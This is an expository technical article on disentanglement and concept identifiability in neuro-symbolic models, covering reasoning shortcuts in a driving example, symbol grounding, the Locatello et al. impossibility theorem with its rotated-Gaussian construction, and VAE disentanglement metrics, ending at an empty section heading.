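# Disentanglement and the identification of concepts in neuro-symbolic models

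## Neuro-symbolic models and what it means to identify a concept

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples to recognise patterns in images, sound or text, with symbolic systems, which draw conclusions from explicit rules. One common design, the neuro-symbolic predictor, first turns raw input into a handful of named, human-readable properties, called concepts, and then uses logic to derive an answer from them. Engineers want such models for work like driving or medical diagnosis, where the answer has to respect known constraints and a person has to be able to check the reasons for it. Much of that appeal depends on whether each concept's name matches what the network has learned to detect.

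### The parts of a predictor

The standard illustration is a self-driving car. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, used it with a rule that made no use of green lights; a slightly fuller version runs as follows. The car receives an image from a dashboard camera and must choose between two labels, "go" and "stop". It goes exactly when the light is green and there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian. Otherwise it stops. In symbols:

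$$\text{go} \Leftrightarrow \text{green} \land \lnot\text{red} \land \lnot\text{pedestrian}$$

The input is the image, a grid of pixel values. The rule is written in terms of concepts such as pedestrians, so it cannot apply to the pixels directly. A neural network, the concept extractor, first maps the image to a probability for each of the three concepts. The inference layer then combines those probabilities with the rule to produce the label.

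Suppose the extractor outputs 0.1 for green light, 0.9 for red light and 0.2 for pedestrian, the figures that Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use in their own walk-through. In a probabilistic predictor, the inference layer adds up the probability of every combination of concepts that leads to a given label:

$$p(y \mid x; K) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c; K)\, p(c \mid x)$$

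Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the label, $K$ the rule, and $c$ runs over the eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no concepts. The rule fixes one label for each combination, so $p(y \mid c; K)$ is either 1 or 0. Only one combination leads to "go". If the three concepts are independent given the image, that combination has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.008, so the car stops.

Other designs handle the rule differently. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. The semantic loss turns the rule into a penalty that applies only during training. Abductive learning infers concept values that would explain the correct label. The designs can give different labels when the extractor spreads its probability over several combinations of concepts, but when it puts all its probability on one combination, they all give the label that ordinary logic would give.

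Training needs supervision, which means someone has to annotate the examples with correct answers. Label supervision gives the correct action for each image. Concept supervision marks the lights and pedestrians, which takes far more work because a person has to annotate each concept in each image. Most predictors therefore train on labels alone. Training adjusts the network to make the correct labels as probable as possible, but never compares the predicted concepts with what was in the street.

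### A wrong concept behind a right label

Suppose an extractor's red-light output fires for a red light or a pedestrian, and its pedestrian output never fires. The same extractor is used in both a car and an ambulance. In an emergency the ambulance may cross red lights, so its rule is to go exactly when no pedestrian is in the way.

| True scene | Concepts the model reports | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
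|---|---|---|---|
| Green light, empty road | green | go (correct) | go (correct) |
| Red light, empty road | red | stop (correct) | go (correct) |
| Green light, pedestrian | green, red | stop (correct) | go (should stop) |
| Red light, pedestrian | red | stop (correct) | go (should stop) |

The car acts correctly in all eight combinations, not only the four in the table, because "no red light and no pedestrian" is the same condition as "nothing that is either a red light or a pedestrian". More data would not help. Marconato and colleagues (2026) point out that the confusion can persist even when the training set is free of noise and contains every combination of concepts. They call it a reasoning shortcut, a solution that predicts the labels correctly under the rules while assigning wrong values to concepts. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic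 Learning* (2026) describes predictors trained only on task labels that reach near-perfect accuracy this way, so the error can't be seen in the predicted labels.

A model with a reasoning shortcut still predicts labels accurately on data like the training data. Its predictions also still follow the rules, at least if its design enforces them at prediction time, because the label then always fits the concepts the model reports. A predictor trained with the semantic loss has no such guarantee on new inputs, with or without a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues (2026) note that a reasoning shortcut is acceptable for someone who only needs accurate, rule-abiding labels on familiar data.

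When a pedestrian steps out at a green light, the car correctly stops, but its explanation wrongly cites a red light. An engineer reading the log would see a correct action with a plausible cause and not investigate further.

Reusing the extractor is more dangerous. Modular designs are attractive because the extractor can be used under new rules without retraining, but an ambulance using this extractor would drive at pedestrians. Further training can also make the problem worse. If engineers later add stop signs to the car's rule, the network may assign them to the same overloaded "red light" output, since a stop sign also means stop.

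Formal verification uses automated proof to check that a system satisfies a stated property, but the proof can succeed even when the extractor misidentifies the concepts involved. Suppose a safety team wants to prove that the ambulance never moves when a pedestrian is present. The proof tool has no independent information about pedestrians, so "pedestrian" can only mean that the extractor's pedestrian output fires. Since the ambulance rule forbids moving whenever that output fires, the proof succeeds for any extractor, including one that never fires.

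Marconato and colleagues (2026) say they cannot estimate how often this happens in deployed systems, but they list many benchmark studies in which predictors trained in the ordinary way learned wrong concepts.

### Factors, representations and identifiability

Research on what a network can learn about the hidden structure of its input predates research on reasoning shortcuts and supplies most of the vocabulary. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-step process that produces data. First, values are drawn for some latent variables $z$, which shape the data but do not appear in them. Then an observation $x$, such as an image, is produced from those values. A generative model describes both steps. The latent variables stand for the factors of variation, which are the separate properties,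 such as an object's shape, colour or position, from which researchers assume an input arises. In the driving task, these factors are the true state of the lights and whether pedestrians are actually present, but the data set contains only images and actions.

A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes from an input. It is disentangled if a change in one factor of variation changes only one coordinate of the list. Locatello and colleagues observed in 2019 that the field had no single accepted way of making this precise. A definition that has since become common appears in Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, a survey written for statisticians. A learned representation $\hat z$ is disentangled with respect to the true factors $z$ when

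$$\hat z_{\sigma(k)} = g_k(z_k) \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where $\sigma$ is some reordering of the coordinates and each $g_k$ is an invertible function of a single number. Each learned coordinate, in other words, carries exactly one factor, possibly in a different position in the list and possibly on a different scale.

If pictures of discs differ only in size $s$ and brightness $b$, a network that stores brightness first and the logarithm of size second has a disentangled representation. Storing $s+b$ and $s-b$ instead gives an entangled one, because making the disc larger changes both numbers. A decoder can still recover $s$ and $b$ from the sum and difference and redraw every picture exactly, so good reconstructions are no evidence that a representation is disentangled.

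That is the problem of identifiability in miniature. A quantity is identifiable when the available data and assumptions determine it. If images arise as $x = f(z)$, then for any invertible function $m$ it is also true that

$$x = f(m^{-1}(m(z))),$$

so the scrambled variables $m(z)$, together with a mapping that first unscrambles them, generate the same images. Moran and Aragam collect all the functions $m$ that do this without breaking the model's assumptions about the mapping and about the distribution of the latent variables. If the collection contains only the function that changes nothing, the data pin down the model completely. Researchers seldom ask for so much. They decide which changes they can tolerate and then try to show that no others remain. "Identifiable" is therefore shorthand for "identifiable up to" some list of changes, and the usual list is reordering and invertible rescaling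 of single coordinates, which gives back the definition of disentanglement above. For variables with a few discrete values, like most concepts in a neuro-symbolic model, rescaling becomes relabelling. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) states conditions under which the only changes left are to reorder coordinates that have the same number of categories and to relabel the values within each.

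Shrinking the collection takes either more information or more assumptions. An assumption that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well is an inductive bias. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes an early definition by Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 described bias as any basis for preferring one generalisation over another "other than strict consistency with the observed training instances". *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) distinguishes two kinds. One is an assumption about the process that produced the data, for instance that pedestrians turn up regardless of the colour of the light. The other is a restriction on the solutions, for instance building a network that looks at each object in the scene separately. Locatello and colleagues proved that learning disentangled representations from unlabelled data is impossible in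 general without both. Restricting the model rules out some solutions, but the one that remains is correct only if the assumption about the data is true. A bias that is false of the data rules out just as many solutions but leaves a wrong one.

### Names as a further demand

For many purposes, reordering is harmless. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) calls identification up to reordering the "gold standard" because many later tasks don't depend on a variable's position in the list. A classifier trained afterwards on the discs will learn to use size whether it is the first number or the second.

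By contrast, a neuro-symbolic model's rules exist before the network has learned anything, and they refer to concepts by name. In the driving example, the three yes-or-no concepts can trade places in six ways, and each concept's "yes" and "no" can be swapped or left alone, which gives eight combinations. There are therefore 48 possible extractors, all perfectly disentangled. Training on the car's actions eliminates most of them. For example, an extractor that only reversed the meaning of "pedestrian" would make the car stop at the wrong times. But six of the 48 produce the right action in every scene, because the rule requires a green light, no red light and no pedestrian, and the result is the same whichever output carries which condition. One of the six is the intended extractor. Another swaps red lights and pedestrians. In a third, the "green light" output fires when there is no red light,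 and the "red light" output fires when there is no green light.

With the swapped extractor, the ambulance stops at red lights and drives at pedestrians. This extractor keeps the concepts separate and loses no information, but it attaches their names to the wrong things. The earlier extractor, which merged the two concepts, is not among the 48 because merging loses information.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad drew the relevant distinction in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which asks how the symbols in a formal system could mean anything except through the people who read them. He compared the difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, in which every unknown word leads only to more unknown words. Symbol grounding connects symbols to the things they stand for, and Harnad separated two abilities that it involves, discrimination and identification. Discrimination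 is a relative judgment of whether two inputs are the same or different, and how different, which a person can make without knowing what either input is. Identification is an absolute judgment that gives a whole class of inputs its own name, such as reliably calling a horse a horse and not a mule.

By this standard, the swapped extractor discriminates perfectly but identifies the concepts badly, while the merged one fails at both for pedestrians and red lights. Marconato and colleagues (2026) describe reasoning shortcuts in the same terms, as cases where a model discriminates well enough for its task without fully identifying the concepts.

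Harnad added that names are "usually arbitrary", but neuro-symbolic models are more constrained. Any word not already in use could name horses. In the driving task, the concept called "pedestrian" has to be people on the road, because that is what whoever wrote the rule meant by the word. Harnad's example of combining symbols shows why this matters. Someone who has never seen a zebra but can identify horses and stripes can recognise one from the description "horse with stripes", because the new symbol inherits its grounding from the old ones. It would also inherit any mistake in that grounding, as happens with the ambulance.

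The rules themselves have become easier to obtain. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used large language models to translate written descriptions into logical constraints, such as the rule that a car moves forward if the light is green and the road is clear. The formulas often resembled those of human experts. To test translation alone, the paper gave the models a complete list of variables with their names and meanings. It left aside symbol grounding as a separate challenge, which remains even when a formula containing "green" is well written, because the formula does not determine which images make "green" true.

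A proof of identifiability also doesn't show which human concept each factor represents. Moran and Aragam give the example of principal component analysis, a classical method for summarising data, whose components are mathematically well defined but often have no meaning that people can recognise. They add that "meaningful" has no formal definition. Even "size" may refer to physical size, file size or the size of a population, depending on who uses the word. Researchers who want the factors to match human concepts therefore usually add information beyond the raw data, such as concept labels or notes on the conditions under which each example arose.

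## Why unlabelled data cannot single out the concepts

A network cannot reliably separate the factors of variation in unlabelled images unless something other than the images guides it. A concept extractor therefore cannot avoid most labelling costs simply by learning the factors from unlabelled images and then naming them with a handful of labels. For independent, continuous factors, Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that every set of factors that could have produced the images has infinitely many alternatives. Each alternative is a mixture of the original factors and would have produced the same images equally often.

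### The theorem

Take $d$ factors of variation, $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, with $d$ at least 2. The theorem assumes that they are independent and that they vary continuously, so that they have a probability density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. It assumes nothing about how images arise from them. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$, each mapping the range of possible factor values onto itself, for which

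$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u,$$

$$P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u) \ \text{ for all } u.$$

The first line means that a small change in any one original factor changes every coordinate of $f(z)$, whereas in a disentangled representation it would change exactly one. Locatello and colleagues call $z$ and $f(z)$ "completely entangled". The second line means that the new coordinates have the same distribution as the old ones, so they are just as independent.

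Write $\hat z = f(z)$ and imagine two worlds. In the first, nature draws $z$ and makes an image from it. In the second, nature draws $\hat z$, undoes $f$, and then makes the image in the same way as before. Both worlds produce the same images with the same frequencies:

$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz = \int p(x \mid \hat z)\,p(\hat z)\,d\hat z .$$

Suppose a training method, given only the images, finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to $z$. In the second world the method receives the same images and returns the same representation, but the true factors there are $\hat z$, and the representation mixes them. So the method fails in at least one of the two worlds, and it is impossible to tell from the images which world produced them.

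Even an infinite supply of unlabelled images would not remove the ambiguity. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) contrast this with supervised learning in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Even a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples, approaches the best possible accuracy as labelled data accumulate.

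### A detour through Gaussians

The proof is short and constructs $f$ explicitly. It depends on a peculiarity of the Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. If $d$ independent variables $n_1, \dots, n_d$ each follow a standard Gaussian, their joint density is

$$p(n) = (2\pi)^{-d/2} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert n \rVert^2\right),$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The cloud of points is perfectly round, so it can turn about its centre and look exactly as it did. In the notation of *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), if $Z$ is standard Gaussian then so is $QZ$ for every orthogonal matrix $Q$, meaning every matrix that preserves lengths and angles.

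Unlike a standard Gaussian, most distributions change when rotated. Two independent uniform variables, for example, fill a square, which becomes a diamond when turned by 45 degrees. To mix such factors without changing their joint distribution, we can convert them into independent standard Gaussians, rotate those, and convert the results back.

First, replace each factor by its percentile, $g_i(z) = P(z_i \le \text{its value})$. Percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the original distribution was. Second, replace each percentile by the standard Gaussian value that has that percentile, $h_i(u) = \psi^{-1}(u_i)$, where $\psi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The result is a round cloud. Third, multiply by an orthogonal matrix $A$, which leaves the cloud as it was but moves the individual points. Finally, run the first two steps backwards:

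$$f = g^{-1} \circ h^{-1} \circ A \circ h \circ g .$$

The final step restores the original distribution of each coordinate separately, so the coordinates remain independent. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) gives the same map in one line and calls it the "rotated-Gaussian" map.

It remains to check that each coordinate of $f$ depends on every coordinate of $u$. The maps $g$ and $h$ and their inverses are increasing and act on each coordinate separately, so only the matrix $A$ can combine coordinates. By the chain rule, $\partial f_i / \partial u_j$ is $A_{ij}$ multiplied by positive numbers, so all the derivatives are non-zero as long as $A$ has no zero entry.

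An orthogonal matrix that only reorders the factors is full of zeros, so Locatello and colleagues need a supply of others. They pick a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 and form a vector $v$ of length one, with $v_1 = \sqrt{\alpha}$ and every other entry equal to $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/(d-1)}$. The matrix is then

$$A = I - 2vv^{\mathsf T}.$$

The matrix $A$ is orthogonal, since $A^{\mathsf T}A = I - 4vv^{\mathsf T} + 4v(v^{\mathsf T}v)v^{\mathsf T} = I$. It is a reflection rather than a rotation, but a reflection also leaves a round cloud unchanged. Its diagonal entries are $1 - 2v_i^2$ and its off-diagonal entries are $-2v_iv_j$, and none of them is zero. (The paper's appendix omits the 2 from the off-diagonal entries. The proof still holds, because it only needs them to be nonzero, but the printed formula gives a matrix that is not orthogonal.) Every choice of $\alpha$ gives a different matrix,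 so the family is infinite.

### The construction with numbers

Return to the discs that differ only in size and brightness, and let both factors be uniform between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$ the vector is $v = (\sqrt{0.2}, \sqrt{0.8})$ and the matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For example, a disc might have size 0.5 and brightness 0.841. The factors are already uniform, so the first step changes nothing. The Gaussian values at those percentiles are 0 and 1. Multiplying by $A$ gives −0.8 and −0.6, whose percentiles are 0.212 and 0.274. The table also shows the effect of changing only one factor.

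| Size, brightness | Gaussian values | After multiplying by $A$ | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.841 | 0, 1 | −0.8, −0.6 | 0.212, 0.274 |
| 0.841, 0.841 | 1, 1 | −0.2, −1.4 | 0.421, 0.081 |

Between the first and second rows, only brightness rises, and both new coordinates fall. Between the second and third rows, only size rises, and one new coordinate rises while the other falls. Both coordinates change in each case, so neither measures size or brightness alone. Yet across all discs, the new coordinates are spread evenly over the unit square, exactly as size and brightness are.

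This $f$ is its own inverse, because reflecting twice restores the original point. Applying the same steps to (0.212, 0.274) returns (0.5, 0.841). So the same function converts size and brightness to the new coordinates and back. A person looking at the discs has no doubt that size and brightness are the natural pair, but that judgment comes from how humans see discs, not from the statistics of the pictures.

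The theorem requires only that the derivatives be non-zero, so a "completely entangled" $f$ may mix the factors very little. With two factors and $\alpha$ close to 0, the off-diagonal entries are tiny and $f$ barely changes the factors, apart from reversing one of them. With $\alpha$ close to 0.5, it almost swaps them, which is also harmless. Mixing is worst at $\alpha \approx 0.146$, where all four entries have the same magnitude. The alternatives to the true factors therefore range from near-copies to even blends, and the images provide no basis for preferring any of them.

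The construction is even simpler for many networks used in practice. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) points out that popular deep generative models, such as variational autoencoders, already assume Gaussian latent variables, so they need no conversion to percentiles and back. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) describes how the first layer of the image-producing network can absorb the rotation. This layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$. If we replace $W$ by $WA^{\mathsf T}$ and feed in $An$ instead of $n$, the rest of the network receives the same numbers as before. The altered network has the same layers and the same number of weights, so by that measure it is no more complicated than the original.

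### What was known before

The difficulty long predates the term "disentanglement". Independent component analysis is a family of statistical methods for recovering independent sources from observations that mix them. The usual example is a party where several microphones each record a mix of several voices.

When the mixing is linear, $x = As$, the methods succeed. The sources are identifiable up to reordering and rescaling, provided that at most one of them is Gaussian. The reason can be read off the density. If variables are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of terms that each involve one variable, so its mixed second derivatives are all zero. Suppose someone applies an orthogonal matrix with entries $a_{ki}$ to independent sources and wants the results to be independent too. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* shows that this requires

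$$\sum_i a_{ki}\, a_{li}\, (\log p_i)'' = 0 \quad \text{for all } k \neq l$$

at every point. For standard Gaussians the second derivative is the constant −1, and the sum vanishes for every orthogonal matrix, because its rows are perpendicular. For any other smooth density the second derivative varies from place to place, and then only matrices that reorder the sources or flip their signs will do. It is the corners of the square, so to speak, that give the rotation away.

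Once the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, the corners are no use. The first two steps of the construction above turn any continuous distribution into a Gaussian one, so an assumption that the sources are non-Gaussian has no bite. The mathematician Georges Darmois had a construction to this effect in 1952. Given two observed variables, keep $x_1$ as the first "source" and define the second as

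$$y = P(x_2 < \xi_2 \mid x_1 = \xi_1),$$

the percentile of $x_2$ among the cases that share the same $x_1$. A percentile is uniform whatever $x_1$ happens to be, so $y$ is independent of $x_1$.

Suppose an instrument records the sum and the difference of each disc's size and brightness. A disc with size 0.2 and brightness 0.6 has sum 0.8 and difference −0.4. Among discs with sum 0.8, size is spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, so this disc sits at the 25th percentile of the difference. Darmois's method describes it by the pair (0.8, 0.25), and over all discs those two numbers are independent. "Size plus brightness" therefore passes the test of independence as a source. In general, any observed variable could count as an independent component, a consequence that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd. In a photograph, that would include the grey value of a single pixel.

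Aapo Hyvärinen and P. Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999. As Khemakhem and colleagues restate the result, any continuous random vector can be transformed into independent standard Gaussians so that the first new variable is a stretched version of the first old one. The proof transforms the variables one at a time, making each independent of those before it.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* describes the 2019 theorem as "a slight variation" on Darmois. Locatello's doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), argues that the theorem added more. The 1999 transformation maps observations to candidate sources, so it needs as many observed variables as sources and no randomness in between. Locatello and colleagues' $f$ maps factors to factors, so camera noise and the number of pixels don't affect it. This matters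 in practice because a photograph has thousands of pixels and perhaps a dozen factors.

The older result also showed only that alternative solutions exist. Its step-by-step procedure would only rescale factors that are already independent if applied to them directly. The 2019 theorem guarantees alternatives in which every coordinate mixes every factor, which is the very failure that disentanglement researchers hope to avoid. Both assessments seem fair, since the mathematical step was small but the theorem put an old result into the terms of a field whose members were publishing unsupervised methods as though the obstacle did not exist.

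### Concepts with only two values

A theorem about densities does not cover most symbols. "Red light", for example, is either true or false, and percentiles of a yes-or-no variable are of little use. Locatello and colleagues do not treat this case. The counts below are an original calculation for illustration.

Suppose that red lights and pedestrians occur independently, each in half of the images, and that the images fall into four visibly different groups, one for each combination. A network without labels can then tell the groups apart, but there are 4! = 24 ways to assign a different pair of output bits to each group. Since every group contains a quarter of the images, the two output bits are independent under all 24 assignments, and each equals 1 for half of the images. The data therefore cannot rule out any of the assignments.

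Eight of the 24 keep the concepts disentangled. They at most swap the two concepts and reverse the meaning of one or both. The other 16 mix the concepts: one output bit indicates whether exactly one of the two things is present (or the reverse), and the other indicates one of the original concepts. The disentangled share falls quickly as concepts are added. If the three concepts of the driving task are all fair and independent, 8! = 40,320 assignments preserve the distribution, and only the 48 counted earlier keep the concepts separate.

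Fair bits are a special case, though, much as Gaussians are in the linear theory. Suppose red lights appear in 30% of the images and pedestrians in 40%, still independently. The four groups now differ in size:

| | Pedestrian | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| No red light | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Two bits are independent exactly when the products of the diagonally opposite cells are equal. Here 0.12 × 0.42 and 0.18 × 0.28 are both 0.0504. The other two ways to split the four numbers into opposite pairs give unequal products, 0.1176 against 0.0216 and 0.0756 against 0.0336. Each way of pairing accounts for eight of the 24 assignments, so requiring independence leaves only the eight harmless ones. The other 16 make the bits dependent. For example, the bit for "exactly one of the two" is true in 60% of the images with a red light and in 40% of the rest, so it is not independent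 of the red-light bit.

If the designer also knows the two frequencies and requires the assignment to match them, only one assignment remains. Even the names are then correct, because no two groups are the same size.

Unlabelled data can therefore sometimes single out discrete concepts, but never continuous ones. An assignment has to move each group of images as a whole, along with its probability, so groups with different probabilities cannot take each other's places. A continuous distribution has no such indivisible groups, so the theorem's $f$ can rearrange it freely.

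The success is fragile. If even one concept is true in exactly half the images, eight of the mixed assignments become possible again. If both concepts have a frequency of 49%, the difference that rules out the mixed assignments shrinks to two percentage points, and it takes about 10,000 images before that is twice its standard error. The success also depends heavily on the assumption that the images form four distinct groups. Real street scenes vary continuously in many other ways. A network that is free to split the images by the brightness of the sky, for example, can produce a bit that is true in exactly 30% of them and has nothing to do with traffic lights.

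### Why the model and the data both need a bias

A bias on the model helps only if the matching assumption about the data is true. In Gresele and colleagues' formalism, a designer chooses a class of models, each with a mixing function and a source distribution. If the class is identifiable and contains the true process, a model from it fitted to unlimited data will match that process up to tolerable changes. The designer can choose how narrow the class is, but whether it contains the true process depends on how the data were actually generated.

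Linear independent component analysis makes its class identifiable by allowing only invertible linear mixing and at most one Gaussian source. Both restrictions are needed. Under linear mixing, rotating Gaussian sources gives other sources that fit the data equally well, and requiring non-Gaussian sources doesn't rule out the rotated-Gaussian map if the mixing can be arbitrary. The two restrictions together identify the sources only when the data really are linear mixtures of such sources, but the algorithm returns components even when they are not.

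In the two-bit example, a false assumption of independence can exclude every correct answer and keep every wrong one. Suppose the output bits must still be independent, but red lights appear in half of the images. Pedestrians appear in 80% of the images with a red light and 20% of those without, because people cross when the cars have to stop. The true concepts are now strongly dependent, so all eight harmless assignments violate the requirement. The bit for "exactly one of the two" is true in 20% of the images with a red light and 20% of those without, so it is independent of the red-light bit. By the same calculation as before, all 16 mixed assignments pass. Nothing in the unlabelled images would alert the designer, because the output bits are independent, as required.

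### How far the result reaches

Separating factors without labels may still be possible on real data. Locatello and colleagues note that the theorem concerns arbitrary generative models, and that real ones may have structure which a suitable bias can exploit. In the disc example, a program that draws from the scrambled coordinates must first compute Gaussian values, reflect them and convert them back, so a preference for simple drawing programs might well pick out size and brightness. Gresele and colleagues observe that the scrambled mixing function depends on the distribution of the sources, which would be an odd coincidence if the two arose independently. But each case needs its own argument. In a network with Gaussian latent variables, the first layer absorbs the rotation, so a preference for small networks would not distinguish the rotated variables from the original ones.

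The assumption of independent factors is less of a limitation than it looks. Locatello and colleagues proved the theorem only for that case and wrote in a footnote that they expected it to extend. Khemakhem and colleagues gave the argument. Take factors with any continuous joint distribution, use the 1999 transformation $g$ to turn them into independent Gaussians, multiply by an orthogonal matrix $M$, and undo the transformation:

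$$z' = g^{-1}(M g(z)).$$

The new variables have the same joint distribution as the old, including any correlations. Even a designer who knew exactly how often every combination of factor values occurs would therefore be unable to recover the factors from the images. An additional observation that shifts the distribution of the factors, such as a class label or the time at which each image was taken, can make recovery possible. The proofs also treat the images as independent draws, so they leave out the information in the order of video frames.

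Task labels are additional information too, and a neuro-symbolic predictor has them. Suppose the rule is that a disc counts as large when its size exceeds 0.5. The third disc in the table above has size 0.841, but its first scrambled coordinate is 0.421, so a model that used that coordinate as "size" would get the label wrong. One labelled example is enough to reject this model if the rule is fixed. If the model also learns its rule, it can learn one that unscrambles the coordinates before comparing the size with 0.5, and get every label right. The theorem therefore does not determine what a predictor with labels and rules can learn.

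Locatello's thesis describes the purely unlabelled setting as somewhat rare, since in real applications something is usually known about how the data were collected. In 2019, however, several unsupervised methods were thought to produce disentangled representations, which the theorem seemed to rule out. According to the thesis, the group first set out to find the "secret ingredient", the hidden bias that made those methods work, and trained more than 12,000 models to look for it.

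## What happens when models are trained and chosen without labels

Locatello and colleagues trained six leading unsupervised methods under the same conditions to see whether a hidden bias might make them work despite the theorem. They used images whose true factors they knew but withheld from the models. No method separated the factors reliably. Some runs did well, but the researchers found no way to identify them without labels.

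### Variational autoencoders and their penalties

All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compresses an image into a few numbers and redraws it from them. The encoder maps an image $x$ to a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$ for each latent coordinate, of which there were ten in this study. The program draws each coordinate at random from the Gaussian with that mean and variance, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the image from the result. Training minimises

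$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\left[-\log p(x\mid z)\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second measures how far the encoder's Gaussians are from standard ones, and it equals

$$\tfrac12\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-\log\sigma_j^2-1\right).$$

A coordinate that stores something precisely has a small variance, which makes $-\log\sigma_j^2$ large. This raises the loss, so training limits how precisely the network stores information. Each of the six methods changes this loss, and the user must choose how strongly.

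| Method | Change to the loss | Strengths tried |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | multiplies the second term by β | 1 to 16 |
| AnnealedVAE | holds the second term near a target that rises during training | final target 5 to 100 |
| FactorVAE | penalises total correlation, estimated with an extra network | 10 to 100 |
| β-TCVAE | penalises total correlation, estimated from samples | 1 to 10 |
| DIP-VAE-I | penalises covariance between the coordinates' means | 1 to 50 |
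| DIP-VAE-II | penalises covariance between the sampled coordinates | 1 to 50 |

Total correlation is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z)\,\|\,\prod_j q(z_j))$, where $q(z)$ is the distribution of the sampled coordinates over all images. It is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. A β above 1 also encourages independence, but it penalises the information the coordinates carry about the image as well, so FactorVAE and β-TCVAE target only the total correlation.

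The penalties mostly worked as intended, and the sampled coordinates were largely uncorrelated. But in practice people use the means as the representation, and with β-VAE and β-TCVAE a stronger penalty made the means more correlated. Only DIP-VAE-I, which penalises that correlation directly, kept it consistently low. Even full independence would not have guaranteed disentanglement, because the theorem's scrambled factors are also independent.

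### Scoring a representation against the true factors

All six metrics in the study require the true factors. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE metrics hold one factor fixed across a batch of images and test whether a simple classifier can identify that factor from the representation. The SAP score compares the two coordinates that best predict each factor, and modularity checks whether each coordinate carries information about only one factor. The other two metrics, the mutual information gap (MIG) and DCI disentanglement, are easy to calculate by hand.

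The MIG starts from mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For each factor $z_k$, take the coordinate $v_{j_k}$ that reveals most about it, subtract the information in the runner-up, and divide by the factor's entropy $H(z_k)$. Then average over the $K$ factors:

$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(v_{j_k};z_k)-\max_{j\neq j_k}I(v_j;z_k)}{H(z_k)}.$$

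DCI disentanglement starts from a table $R$ of how much a predictor relies on each coordinate to recover each factor. Dividing each column by its sum gives shares, whose entropy $H_j$ is scaled so that an even split gives 1. The score is $\sum_j\rho_j(1-H_j)$, where $\rho_j$ is column $j$'s sum divided by the table's total.

Suppose each disc from earlier is equally likely to be small or large, and equally likely to be dark or bright, so each factor has an entropy of one bit. Both calculations use the made-up numbers below, although the study got its DCI table from decision trees.

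| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The gap is 0.9 for size and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for brightness, so the MIG, which is their mean, is 0.5. For DCI, coordinates 2 and 3 each carry one factor and score 1. Coordinate 1 has shares of 0.9 and 0.1, whose entropy is 0.469, so it scores 1 − 0.469 = 0.531. The column sums are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4, and the weighted average is (1.0 × 0.531 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 1.9 ≈ 0.75.

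If a single coordinate held the 0.9 bits about brightness that coordinates 2 and 3 share, the MIG would rise to 0.85 and DCI would stay at 0.75. The MIG penalises a factor spread over several coordinates, whereas DCI penalises a coordinate that mixes several factors. The two scores also disagree on real models. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) varied one coordinate at a time in two models and redrew the image. The models looked about equally disentangled, but one had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI score of 0.77, while the other had a MIG of 0.33 and a DCI score of 0.94.

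These metrics also assume a single correct list of factors. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, object that colour can be described equally well by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, yet a model scores lower if it learns a different description from the one the metric uses. This objection is fair for a general-purpose representation but weaker for a neuro-symbolic model, because a rule about hue can only be applied directly if the model represents hue.

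### What made the difference between runs

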